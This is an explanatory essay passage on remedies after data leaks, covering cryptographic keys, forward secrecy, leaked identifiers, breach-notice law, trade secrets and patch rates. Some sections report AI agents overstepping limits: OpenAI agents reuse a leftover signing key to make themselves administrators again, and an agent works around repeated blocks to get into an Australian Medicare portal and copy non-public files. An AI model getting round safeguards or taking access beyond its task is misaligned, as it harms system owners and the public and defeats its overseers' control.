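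A stolen key can also let an intruder back in if a copy survives the clean-up. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and token-forging code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server. They used these to make themselves administrators again. Investigators therefore have to look for stored copies of stolen keys as well as evidence that the keys were used, and replace any signing key that an intruder could have read.

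The agents had also used leaked credentials at other companies. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts at four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack and said it was notifying the services. OpenAI had "not seen evidence of broader impact" there, but the services' own logs would be a better source than OpenAI's.

### Keys that decrypt

The use of a stolen decryption key may never appear in a log, because someone who already has the encrypted data can decrypt it without contacting a verifier.

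Suppose the medical-supplies company encrypts a backup every night with the same key. A stranger copies Monday's backup and finds the key on Tuesday, and the company switches to a new key on Wednesday. He can't read Wednesday's backup, but he can read Monday's for as long as he keeps it. He can also read Sunday's if it is still stored under the old key and he gets hold of it later. The company should re-encrypt its remaining backups and delete the old versions. It also has to work out who could have copied any backup encrypted with the old key, even long before the key leaked.

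The company can keep more control by using a *key service*, which decrypts data on request and never hands out the key. A stranger with a copied backup then needs a credential for the key service to read it, and the service's log shows what he asked it to decrypt. The company can stop him from decrypting more by revoking that credential. Rotating the encryption key wouldn't stop him, because key services usually keep old versions of the key so that customers can still read old data. Even after the credential is revoked, he keeps anything he has already decrypted.

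### Forward secrecy

A website's stolen private key can expose recorded traffic in the same way if the site used the older method of agreeing on encryption keys. With that method, the browser chose a secret for each session, encrypted it with the site's public key and sent it to the site, so anyone with the private key can decrypt every recorded session.

*Forward secrecy* means that stealing a long-term key doesn't expose past sessions. The usual method is a *Diffie–Hellman exchange*, in which the browser and the site create a shared secret without sending it. They publicly agree on a prime number *p* and another number *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *gᵃ* by *p*. The site picks its own secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, so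 both get *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*.

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15:

- the browser sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8;
- the site sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19;
- the browser calculates 19⁶ mod 23 = 2, and the site calculates 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small, he can try every possible *a*, but with a prime of several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to find *a* on an ordinary computer. The two sides derive their encryption keys from the shared number, then erase *a*, *b* and those keys when the session ends.

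The site's long-term private key only signs the site's half of the exchange, so the browser knows who sent it. Stealing that key doesn't help a thief find *a* or *b* for past sessions. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped the older method of sending the session secret encrypted with the site's public key.

Forward secrecy does not protect messages that either side has stored. It also depends on both sides erasing the temporary secrets. Some servers using older TLS versions use a long-lived key to let browsers resume sessions, and anyone who stole that key could decrypt the recorded sessions it protected. A large enough quantum computer could break the key exchange, so browsers and websites have begun to combine it with methods designed to resist quantum attacks.

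Forward secrecy doesn't protect future messages if a thief has copied the current session's keys. Messaging apps such as Signal deal with this by repeating the Diffie–Hellman exchange as people reply to each other. A thief who copies the keys from a phone but then loses access to it can usually read only a few more messages before the keys change.

### The AACS disc key

Film companies can't use forward secrecy for discs, because a disc has to play for years, including in players that may not exist when the factory makes the disc. HD DVD and Blu-ray discs used the AACS encryption system. The AACS licensing body gave each licensed player a set of secret keys, and each disc carried a block of data that the player used with those keys to decrypt the film. The player calculated a *processing key* from its own keys, used it to unlock another key from the block, and so on until it reached the key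 for the film.

The licensing body revoked a player's keys by changing the block on new discs so that those keys no longer led to a usable processing key. Other players could still play the new discs. This worked unusually well for revoking a decryption key, because each new disc carried the update to its buyer.

In February 2007, someone on an internet forum published a processing key that worked for all the discs released by then. In April, the licensing body announced that it had revoked the keys of some software players. Users of those players had to update them before they could watch new releases.

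New discs could use a different processing key, but discs with the old block stamped into them were already in shops and people's homes. The published key still decrypted those discs, and players needed no outside authorization to use it. The licensing body also sent legal demands to websites that displayed the key, which was only 32 characters long. When the news site Digg removed the key, so many users posted it that the site stopped deleting it on 1 May.

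In May, people extracted the next processing key from a preview copy of the *Matrix* films, about a week before discs that used it went on sale. The licensing body could replace that key too, but only for discs that hadn't been made yet.

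## Personal data that cannot be reissued

The AACS licensing body could at least put a new key on its next discs. People whose personal data leaks can sometimes do the same by getting a new card or phone number, but they cannot get a new medical history. Other details, such as a home address, can in principle be replaced, but few people would accept the expense and disruption.

### What it takes to replace each item

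A card number is the easiest to replace. The bank issues a new one, usually free and within days, and the customer updates any subscriptions that used the old one. A bank account number takes more work to replace, because employers and landlords need the new one too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a recent breach at Origin Energy, an Australian supplier, that exposed card and bank account details of around 900,000 current and former customers.

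Anyone can get a new e-mail address or phone number, but they then have to tell their friends and update every account that used the old one. Missing an account can be dangerous, because phone companies give old numbers to new customers, who could then receive the account's login codes. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States*, examined 259 numbers that two carriers were offering to new subscribers and found that 171 were still linked to someone's account on a popular website.

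National identity numbers are harder to change. The US Social Security Administration will assign a new number to a victim of identity theft who is still being harmed by misuse of the old one, or to someone facing harassment, abuse or danger to life. It also does so in a few other cases, such as when two people have the same number. A lost or stolen card doesn't qualify without evidence of misuse, so most victims of a leak have to wait until they are harmed before they can apply.

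A new number doesn't get rid of the old one. The agency links the two in its records, and tax offices, banks and credit bureaus may keep using the old number. The agency also warns that borrowing can be harder under the new number, because it may come with no credit history.

The only way to replace a home address is to move. A 2022 breach at the Australian phone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers and exposed home addresses along with driver's licence and passport numbers. Governments could issue new documents, but hardly anyone would move because of the breach. Some US states give stalking victims a substitute postal address, though this works best if their real address hasn't already leaked.

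Fingerprints last a lifetime, and nobody can replace them after a leak. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that intruders had copied background-check files on 21.5 million people. OPM first estimated that 1.1 million people had their fingerprints stolen, then raised the figure to 5.6 million. It said that thieves could do little with the prints at the time but that this might change as technology improved.

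A genome is also permanent, and close relatives share much of it. In 2023 intruders got into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic-testing company 23andMe by trying passwords that customers had reused from other sites. They then used a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives to copy profile information about 6.9 million people. For most of them, the intruders copied names, ancestry or family connections, not DNA data. A seller advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry. 23andMe reset everyone's password, which was the right repair for the accounts but did not take the lists out of circulation.

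Therapy notes can do more damage than any of these. An intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. In 2020 he demanded 40 bitcoin (roughly €450,000) from the company and began publishing patients' notes. He then e-mailed the patients, asking each for €200 in bitcoin, or €500 if they didn't pay within a day. A Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki in 2024 and sentenced him to more than six years in prison, but by then people had had years to copy the files.

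### Refusing an identifier as proof of identity

A bank uses a Social Security number to tell which of many Maria Garcias it is dealing with, and many institutions also treat knowing the number as evidence that the caller is really her. These uses conflict, because Maria has to give the number to her employer, her bank and the tax office to be identified, but knowing it is good evidence only if nobody else does. After enough leaks, institutions should keep using the number to tell people apart and stop accepting it as evidence of who is calling.

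This remedy is easy to miss because it changes the verifier and leaves the leaked value alone. If every bank stops accepting the number as proof of identity, a thief can't use it to borrow in Maria's name, and she keeps her number.

The US tax agency, the IRS, let people download their past tax records from its website after they gave their Social Security number and other personal details and answered questions about their finances, such as the size of an old loan. Criminals had enough stolen data to pass these checks. The IRS withdrew the service until it had a stronger check, and eventually estimated that the criminals might have got into about 724,000 accounts.

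Taxpayers can also ask the IRS for a six-digit PIN that changes every year. The IRS then rejects an electronic return that has the right Social Security number but the wrong PIN. The number still identifies the taxpayer, and the PIN serves as a credential that the IRS can replace.

Australia does something similar with driver's licences. Each has a licence number and a separate card number, which changes when the driver gets a new card, and the government's document-checking service asks for both. After the Optus breach, the government set up a register of compromised documents, and the service refuses to confirm any document on it. This is close to real revocation, but a shop that only looks at a photocopy of the licence won't know it has been compromised.

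NIST's guidelines for US government services now forbid using personal knowledge to establish someone's identity. *Data Protection* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined six agencies two years after the credit bureau Equifax lost data on about 147 million people. Only two had stopped relying on questions about personal information to verify identity. Some of the others said that the alternatives cost too much or didn't suit everyone. For instance, someone without a mobile phone can't receive a code sent to one.

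Like a reused password, leaked personal data stays useful to a thief as long as any one organisation accepts it as proof of identity. If nineteen lenders demand better proof and the twentieth accepts a name, birth date and Social Security number, the thief will go to the twentieth. The victim can't make that lender change its rules, but a law can. Finland's data protection act forbids organisations from treating the national identity code, alone or with a name, as proof of identity. This helps Vastaamo's former patients, whose identity codes were in the stolen files, but it does nothing about the other information in those files.

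The table tests the remedy on each item.

| Item | Harm that refusing it as proof can stop | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | Purchases, if the bank also asks the customer to approve each one | Little, once the bank has replaced it |
| E-mail address or phone number | Access for a caller who merely quotes it | Spam, scams and unwanted contact |
| National identity number | Loans, accounts and tax refunds in the victim's name | Matching of the victim's records across different leaks |
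| Home address | Access for a caller who quotes it | A visit from a stalker |
| Fingerprint | Logins with a copied print | Recognition of someone who is using another name |
| Genome | Almost nothing, since hardly anyone accepts it as proof | Disclosure of ancestry, disease risks and relatives |
| Medical or therapy record | Access for a caller who quotes details from it | Blackmail, embarrassment and discrimination |

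Login systems can require more than a matching fingerprint. NIST doesn't consider a fingerprint a secret and accepts one for logging in only together with a physical device, such as the person's own phone. A thief with a copy of the print would then need the phone as well. Some systems also store a replaceable template instead of the print. Neither measure helps a US intelligence officer whose prints were in the OPM files. If a foreign government has those prints, its border guards may be able to recognise her whatever name is in her passport.

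Leaked details also help thieves pose as the institution. A caller who knows a woman's Medicare number and her doctor's name sounds like someone from Medicare. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that Services Australia, which runs Medicare and other benefits, had 7 notifiable breaches from malicious or criminal actions in 2022–23 and 82 in 2024–25. Most involved customers who had given their personal information and login details to someone impersonating the agency. So customers also need to stop accepting such details as proof of who is calling, for example by hanging up and calling the agency's published number.

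### What victims are usually offered

A *credit freeze* comes closest to the remedy above. It stops a credit bureau from showing someone's file to new lenders, and most lenders won't open an account without seeing the file. Freezes have been free throughout the US since 2018, but the victim has to request one from each of the three main bureaus and lift it before applying for a loan. A freeze doesn't stop false tax returns or fraud on existing accounts.

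*Credit monitoring* tells victims about a new account after someone has opened it. Companies offer it after almost every large breach, with little evidence that it reduces harm. For *Data Breaches* (2019), the GAO looked for studies comparing identity theft among people with and without such services and found none. It also reported that by September 2018, OPM had committed about $421 million to monitoring, insurance and related services after its own breach. About 3 million people had signed up, and 61 had received insurance payments, averaging $1,800. An early alert may prevent a loss, so the small number of payments doesn't prove that the services were useless. But it does suggest that OPM was insuring against the wrong risk, because credit monitoring can't detect a foreign government using someone's fingerprints. Congress funded the services until September 2026.

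The evidence is better for *notice*, meaning a warning to the people affected. US states passed laws requiring it at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare identity theft before and after each law. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. Victims may have protected themselves, or companies may have taken more care to avoid embarrassment. The effect is modest, and identity theft is a harm that victims can do something about. A patient whose therapy notes leak can use a warning to prepare her family or report a blackmailer, but the warning doesn't make the notes private again.

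A breach notice can also surprise people who didn't know they had an account. In December 2025 intruders compromised more than 400,000 documents at Manage My Health, a New Zealand website for patients' records. The country's privacy commissioner found that many patients hadn't known they had an account, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach* (2026). Some of their information came from a hospital, and a flaw saved it in accounts they had never activated. The company let accounts stay dormant for 24 months, and the commissioner recommended deleting unactivated ones after three months.

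Deletion on this schedule works because it happens before a leak. Deleting data after a leak removes the company's copy but not the thief's. When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, about 1.9 million customers, or 15%, asked it to delete their data. This kept their data from the company's next owner, which is a good reason to ask, but did not affect the profiles that intruders had copied in 2023.

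Asking a thief to delete stolen data is unreliable. PowerSchool, which sells software to schools in North America, paid a ransom after a breach in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the data. A few months later, someone used the same data to demand money from individual school districts.

*Court orders* deter people who can be found and who care about breaking the law. The airline Qantas obtained one in July 2025, after a breach exposed data on 5.7 million customers. The order prohibited anyone from viewing or publishing the data, but hackers published it in October. Such an order may still keep the files off ordinary websites, which matters most for information like therapy notes, because a curious neighbour who reads them can do as much harm as a professional criminal.

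### When a repair removes the duty to warn

European law recognises that some repairs make a warning unnecessary. Article 34 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell people about a breach of their personal data if it is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 34(3) gives three exceptions:

- **(a)** the organisation had already protected the data, for example with encryption, so that an outsider can't understand it;
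- **(b)** the organisation has since taken measures which ensure that the high risk is "no longer likely to materialise";
- **(c)** contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, in which case the organisation has to make a public announcement or do something equally effective.

Revocation can qualify under (b), but only if it comes before the harm. Suppose the medical-supplies company had leaked only the customer's session token, ended the session a minute later, and had complete logs showing that nobody else used the token. The stranger never opened her account and no longer can, so the company has a good case for not writing to her. If he had used the token to read her order history, the company would still need to end the session, but that would not be enough to satisfy (b). Without complete logs, the company couldn't rely on (b) either.

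| What leaked | Can a later measure meet (b)? |
|---|---|
| Session token | Yes, if the shop ends the session before anyone uses it |
| Password | Only partly; the shop can reset its own password but can't protect her e-mail account if she uses the same one there |
| Card number | Often, if the bank cancels it before any fraud |
| National identity number | Hardly, because the shop can't change what every bank accepts |
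| Diagnosis on a public web page | No |
| Diagnosis sent to the wrong clinic | Perhaps, if the clinic is trustworthy and deletes it unread |

The last row shows that even information that cannot be reissued can sometimes qualify. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities gives a similar example, in which the organisation immediately identifies the person who got the data and acts before that person can use it. Such containment works only while the number of possible readers is small and known.

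If one item in a leak can't be revoked, revoking the others doesn't fully repair the leak. The log in the example contained a session token and a diagnosis on the same public page, so the company still has to tell the customer about the diagnosis even after it ends the session. Exception (a) can also stop applying. If a thief has an encrypted file and later gets the key, the data is no longer unintelligible to him, and the company has to assess the risk again.

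Even when an exception applies, Article 33 requires the company to report the breach to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority can disagree with the company and order it to warn people.

### The Medicare statistics portal, 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent looked for ways around repeated blocks until it gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site run by Services Australia.

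The agent didn't use a leaked credential. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email and reconstructs the sequence of events from documents released in parliament.

| Date, Australian time | Event |
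|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI e-mails a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the e-mail in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and informs the government's cyber security centre |
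| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

The government heard nothing for 83 days, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 of them. Anyone else who found the same flaw in that time could have used it too. The government caused part of the delay after the e-mail arrived, because nobody read it for almost a day and a half.

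The files seem to have been fairly harmless. The portal held statistics on matters such as spending, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent copied non-public aggregate health statistics and internal files. In its e-mail, OpenAI mentioned parts of program files and settings, a list of files, and a small test file that the agent had created on the server, and said it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Albanese also said that nobody was believed to have been affected, though the investigation was ongoing.

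This finding of "no evidence" is probably more reliable than most, because OpenAI presumably had a record of the agent's commands and the server's replies, which a company investigating a human intruder almost never gets. OpenAI also offered to share supporting evidence, but it was reporting on its own mistake. The government has published its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders can't compare OpenAI's account with the server's logs.

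In September, Services Australia could still repair the server. The news report *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* says the agency has permanently shut the portal and is moving its public data to the government's general data site. Settings files often contain database passwords, so it would also be prudent to replace any credentials the portal used, whatever OpenAI's review found. This would take little effort because the portal is closing.

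The government could not recall the statistics, but it was in an unusually good position because it knew that OpenAI had the copy and wanted to cooperate. It could ask OpenAI to delete the files from its records and from any data it might use to train another model, and to confirm the deletion in writing. It could also check that nobody could identify a patient from the small groups in the statistics, and then publish them so that the leaked copy no longer gave anyone an advantage.

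Neither option would have helped much once a criminal had patient records. Australia also had a breach of that kind in 2024, when MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, lost personal and health information on about 12.9 million people. The Department of Home Affairs helped coordinate the response, and the company went into administration, citing its limited funds and the cost of dealing with the breach.

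At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. In November the government accepted all the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting of such incidents within a set time. The time limit is still unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

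## Trade secrets and plans after disclosure

The Australian government could ask OpenAI to delete the Medicare files because it knew who had them. The options for the owner of a leaked trade secret also depend on how many people have a copy. If one known competitor has it, a court can order the competitor not to use it, but once the secret is all over the internet, it may no longer be a trade secret.

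### Secrecy as part of the legal definition

A trade secret loses its legal protection once the information is widely known, unlike a patented invention, which the patent owner can publish and still stop others from using. Under the U.S. Code (2021), business or technical information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.

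EU countries had no common definition of a trade secret until 2016, according to *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026). *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) then introduced a definition much like the American one. It requires that the information have commercial value because it is secret, that its holder have taken reasonable steps to protect it, and that it not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information.

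Careful protection is therefore not enough to keep a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, requires the information to be "actually secret". If the whole industry learns a company's formula, the company loses the trade secret, even if it kept the formula in a safe and a thief is to blame. The company may still have a claim against the thief.

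In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that its owner loses this property once others learn the secret or are allowed to use it. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and a federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The court held that the government could owe Monsanto compensation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. But it refused to stop the agency from publishing or using the data, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

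Justice O'Connor wrote separately that publishing Monsanto's earlier data would also have required compensation. She wanted a lower court to examine the agency's internal use of that data further. Internal use could help a competitor get a pesticide approved without paying for its own tests, but only publication would let anyone read the data.

### One recipient or the whole internet

Suppose the medical-supplies company e-mails its pricing formula to one supplier by mistake. If the supplier has signed a confidentiality agreement, the company can enforce it. Even without one, the company can ask the supplier to delete the e-mail, say who has read it and confirm this in writing. If the supplier refuses, a court may order it to return the documents and not to use them. The supplier's staff can't forget what they read, but the rest of the industry still doesn't know the formula, so it can remain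 a trade secret.

None of this works well after publication, as the film industry found with CSS, the encryption system for DVDs. In October 1999 Andrew Bunner posted DeCSS, a program that defeats CSS, on his website. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Free Speech Challenge to Trade Secret Injunction Rejected in California DeCSS Case* (2003) explains that the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued him for an injunction but not damages. The trial court ordered Bunner to stop posting the program but let him link to other sites that had it.

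After an appeal about free speech, the case returned to the California Court of Appeal, which found in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) that the evidence didn't justify the injunction. By the time the association sued, so many people had republished DeCSS that CSS had probably stopped being a trade secret, and an order against Bunner could not make it secret again.

Under the court's ruling, a trade secret may survive an internet posting that is obscure or disappears quickly, because the posting may never reach the people who could profit from it. The law firm DWW stresses in its summary that the rapid republication, rather than the first posting, ended the secrecy. An owner who gets the first copy removed within an hour may therefore still have a trade secret.

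### Head starts and damages

Even after a secret becomes public, a court can sometimes stop someone who took it from benefiting from their early access. A *head-start injunction* bars that person from using the information for about as long as honest competitors would need to catch up.

Suppose a competitor steals the pricing formula in January, and someone else publishes it on 1 April. Other companies can then copy it, but they need four months to build it into their software. An injunction that bars the competitor from using the formula until 1 August would remove its head start, while a permanent injunction would leave it as the only company in the industry that couldn't use the formula.

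A US appeals court approved an order of this kind in *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965). Former 3M employees had used its secrets to develop a competing tape recorder. The trial court barred their company from using the secrets for two years, about as long as an honest competitor would have needed to develop such a machine after 3M's design became public.

The European Union's directive has a similar rule. If a court limits how long an injunction lasts, it must make the injunction long enough to remove any commercial advantage from the infringement. The infringer can ask the court to end the injunction if the information is no longer secret, but not if the infringer helped to make it public, for example by posting it online.

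A head-start injunction would have made little sense against Bunner, who had no competing product to delay. Such an injunction also doesn't restrain the thousands of other people who read a published secret.

Damages can replace some of the lost money. Courts may base them on the owner's lost profits, the infringer's gains, or the fee the infringer would have paid for permission. All three can be hard to prove, because nobody knows how long the secret would have lasted without the theft. A large competitor may be able to pay, but an anonymous poster or a teenager usually can't. An owner who published the secret by accident may have nobody to sue.

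### The Claude Code source leak

Anthropic had that kind of accident on 31 March 2026 with Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which customers install from the package registry npm. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a routine update included an internal debugging file. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage containing the full source code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, soon found it.

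Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a leak of about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging the release, and said that "no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved or exposed". If so, Anthropic had no keys to revoke, and almost nothing it lost could be reissued.

The leaked code showed how Claude Code works, including how it gathers the information a model needs for a task and turns a request into a series of actions, but it didn't include the models themselves. Outside developers had already worked out parts of the program, and Axios says that source material had leaked once before, about a year earlier. The bigger news for competitors was dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had apparently built but not released, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user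 is away.

Anthropic withdrew the update and sent GitHub a takedown request under US copyright law. *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a PCMag article reposted by APH Networks, says GitHub first reported acting against a network of about 8,100 repositories. Some later accounts mistook that figure for the number of takedown notices. The network included many legitimate copies of Anthropic's own public repository, so Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the others.

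The takedown couldn't reach copies on people's own computers, and it didn't cover rewrites. Sigrid Jin, a developer in South Korea, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rebuild the core of the program in a different language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code within hours. According to a press report quoted by Slashdot, the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Claw-Code was still on GitHub on 30 April, when *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) discussed whether it was legal.

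That question remains open. Copyright protects code as written but not the method it carries out, so an independent rewrite would be lawful. Companies used to keep rewrites independent by having one team study the original and describe its functions to another team that never saw the code. Jenkins points out that no court has yet applied this practice to a rewrite by an AI system. It is also unclear how much of the original code is under copyright, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US law requires a human author.

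Even a complete victory over Claw-Code wouldn't restore the trade secret. A court that applied the reasoning in Bunner's case would probably find that the leaked design was no longer secret, because the post announcing the leak had more than 30 million views and programmers had spent days discussing the code. Anthropic could still keep secret later versions and anything the leaked files didn't contain.

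Anthropic could also change its plans. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the company never releases most of its experiments and was "on the fence" about Kairos, the always-on assistant. A competitor that rushed to copy Kairos might copy a product that Anthropic later abandons.

### Making a leaked plan out of date

Changing a leaked plan works like rotating a key. Whoever obtained the old plan still has it, but it no longer describes what will happen. This works only if the owner can change the plan before that person acts on it, and if the old plan doesn't reveal too much about the new one.

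| Leaked information | What the owner can change | Main cost | What the old version still tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting place | The place | Someone may miss the message | Who planned to meet |
| Launch date | The date | Wasted advertising, delayed sales or a rushed product | That the product exists |
| Sealed bid | The price, before the deadline | Less profit or a lower chance of winning | Roughly what the bidder's costs are |
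| Negotiating limit | The alternatives behind it | Time spent finding a better offer | How much the deal was worth before |
| Formula | The formula, for future use | New research, and perhaps a worse result | A method that still works |
| Recorded conversation | Nothing | Does not arise | Everything in it |
| Past decision | What happens next | The cost of reversing it | That the owner once made it |

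Among leaked plans, a meeting place is usually the easiest to change, but the organiser can make the same mistakes as an engineer rotating a key. A guest who doesn't get the message goes to the old place, like a forgotten program that keeps using an old key. If a stranger learned the old place by reading the organiser's e-mail, he can learn the new one the same way unless the organiser first cuts off his access or switches to another channel.

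Changing a bid costs more. Say the medical-supplies company plans to bid €1,000,000 for a hospital contract that would cost it €900,000 to fulfil. A competitor who sees the bid can offer €999,000. The company could lower its bid to €950,000, but that would halve its profit from €100,000 to €50,000. The competitor may also expect the cut and go lower, because the leaked bid suggests how far the company can cut its price. The company might do better to ask the hospital to restart the bidding with new requirements, which would make the leaked figure less informative.

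A negotiating limit is harder to change because it depends on other facts. If a buyer would pay up to €500,000 for a warehouse because the next best one costs that much, a seller who learns this has no reason to believe a sudden claim that the limit is €450,000. The buyer can make the claim true by finding another suitable warehouse for €450,000. She could also refuse to pay more than €450,000, but if the seller won't accept less than €470,000, they lose a deal that would have benefited both.

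Launch plans often leak only in part. In the week before the Claude Code leak, Fortune (2026) obtained a draft blog post in which Anthropic described a new tier of model, larger and more capable than Opus, then its top tier. Anthropic could still change the model's name, price or release date, but it couldn't keep competitors from knowing that it had built the model.

Once a plan has been replaced, the leaked version can mislead whoever holds it. In January 1940 a German officer carrying plans for the invasion of western Europe crash-landed in Belgium, and the Belgians recovered part of the documents. Germany postponed the attack and later moved its main thrust south to the Ardennes. Bad weather and doubts among German generals also influenced these decisions, so historians disagree about how much the leak mattered. When Germany invaded in May, the Allies sent their best forces into Belgium,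 roughly where they would have been needed against the old plan.

Changing the facts can't help when a recorded conversation leaks, because the participants can't change what they said. A past decision is only slightly different, because it can be reversed. If a board secretly votes to close a factory and the minutes leak, it can vote to keep the factory open, but the workers will still know about the first vote.

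### The pricing formula in the leaked log

The medical-supplies company could try to make its leaked pricing formula out of date by changing the numbers in it. Suppose the formula multiplies what the company pays for a product by 1.3, so a product that costs €100 sells for €130. After the leak, the company changes the multiplier to 1.25 and sells the product for €125.

Lowering the multiplier gives up a sixth of the company's margin on every sale and hides very little, because a competitor can see both the old and new prices on the company's website. He can divide the old price by the leaked multiplier to get the cost, €100, then divide the new price by that cost to get the new multiplier. To hide how it sets prices, the company would have to change the structure of the formula, not just a number, and the competitor might still find the old structure useful in his own business.

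The legal position depends on who has read the ticket. Deleting it quickly may save the trade secret if few people have seen it. Before deleting it, the company should save the records of who viewed or downloaded it. If they show a visit from a competitor's network, the company should write to that competitor at once. US law can forbid someone to use a trade secret that reached them by accident, but only if they had reason to know about the accident before they materially changed their position, for example by building new software around the formula.

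A competitor that received such a letter could answer that the formula was never a trade secret, because the company hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect it. The company would then have to explain why an agent that could write to public tickets had access to the formula.

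## Leaked details of software vulnerabilities

The engineer's note in the leaked log describes an unpatched flaw in the shop's software. The company can't take back that information, just as it can't take back the pricing formula, but it can fix the flaw.

### Patching compared with revocation

If only the company runs the faulty code, a patch works about as well as revoking a key, because there is one system to repair. A flaw in a program that thousands of companies run is harder to deal with. Each copy is like a separate verifier that keeps accepting the attack until its owner installs the patch, which the developer can publish but usually can't install for the owner.

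Some owners never install the patch. They may fear that it will break something, or not know that they have the program, which can be built into a control panel or a device. Others have no patch to install because the developer no longer supports their version. In October 2026, when two critical flaws in the web programming language PHP became public, 73% of PHP installations online were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

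Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 installations, and owners patch half of the remaining ones every 30 days. After *t* days, the number still exposed is

100,000 × 2^(−*t*/30).

The last column of the table assumes instead that 9% of owners never patch and the rest patch at the same rate as before.

| Days after the patch | Exposed if everyone patches eventually | Exposed if 9% never patch |
|---|---|---|
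| 1 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 7 | 85,000 | 86,000 |
| 30 | 50,000 | 54,500 |
| 59 | 26,000 | 32,000 |
| 90 | 12,500 | 20,400 |
| 365 | 22 | 9,000 |

Owners who never patch make little difference to the number of exposed installations in the first week, but after a year they account for almost all of them. Patching doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in, so an owner who patches late also has to look for one.

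### How quickly owners patch

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion repair records for flaws that the US agency CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. In 2025, 35% of the affected copies were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Owners seemed unlikely to fix about 9% of the copies soon. If owners patched at a constant rate, 35% after 28 days would mean a half-life of about 18 days. That is faster than in the illustration, but owners have the most reason to fix these flaws quickly. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells tools for managing such repairs.

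Other measurements are worse. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws with known attacks and 107 days for others. These studies cover different organisations and don't all measure from the same starting point, so the difference between 43 and 87 days doesn't show that patching slowed down.

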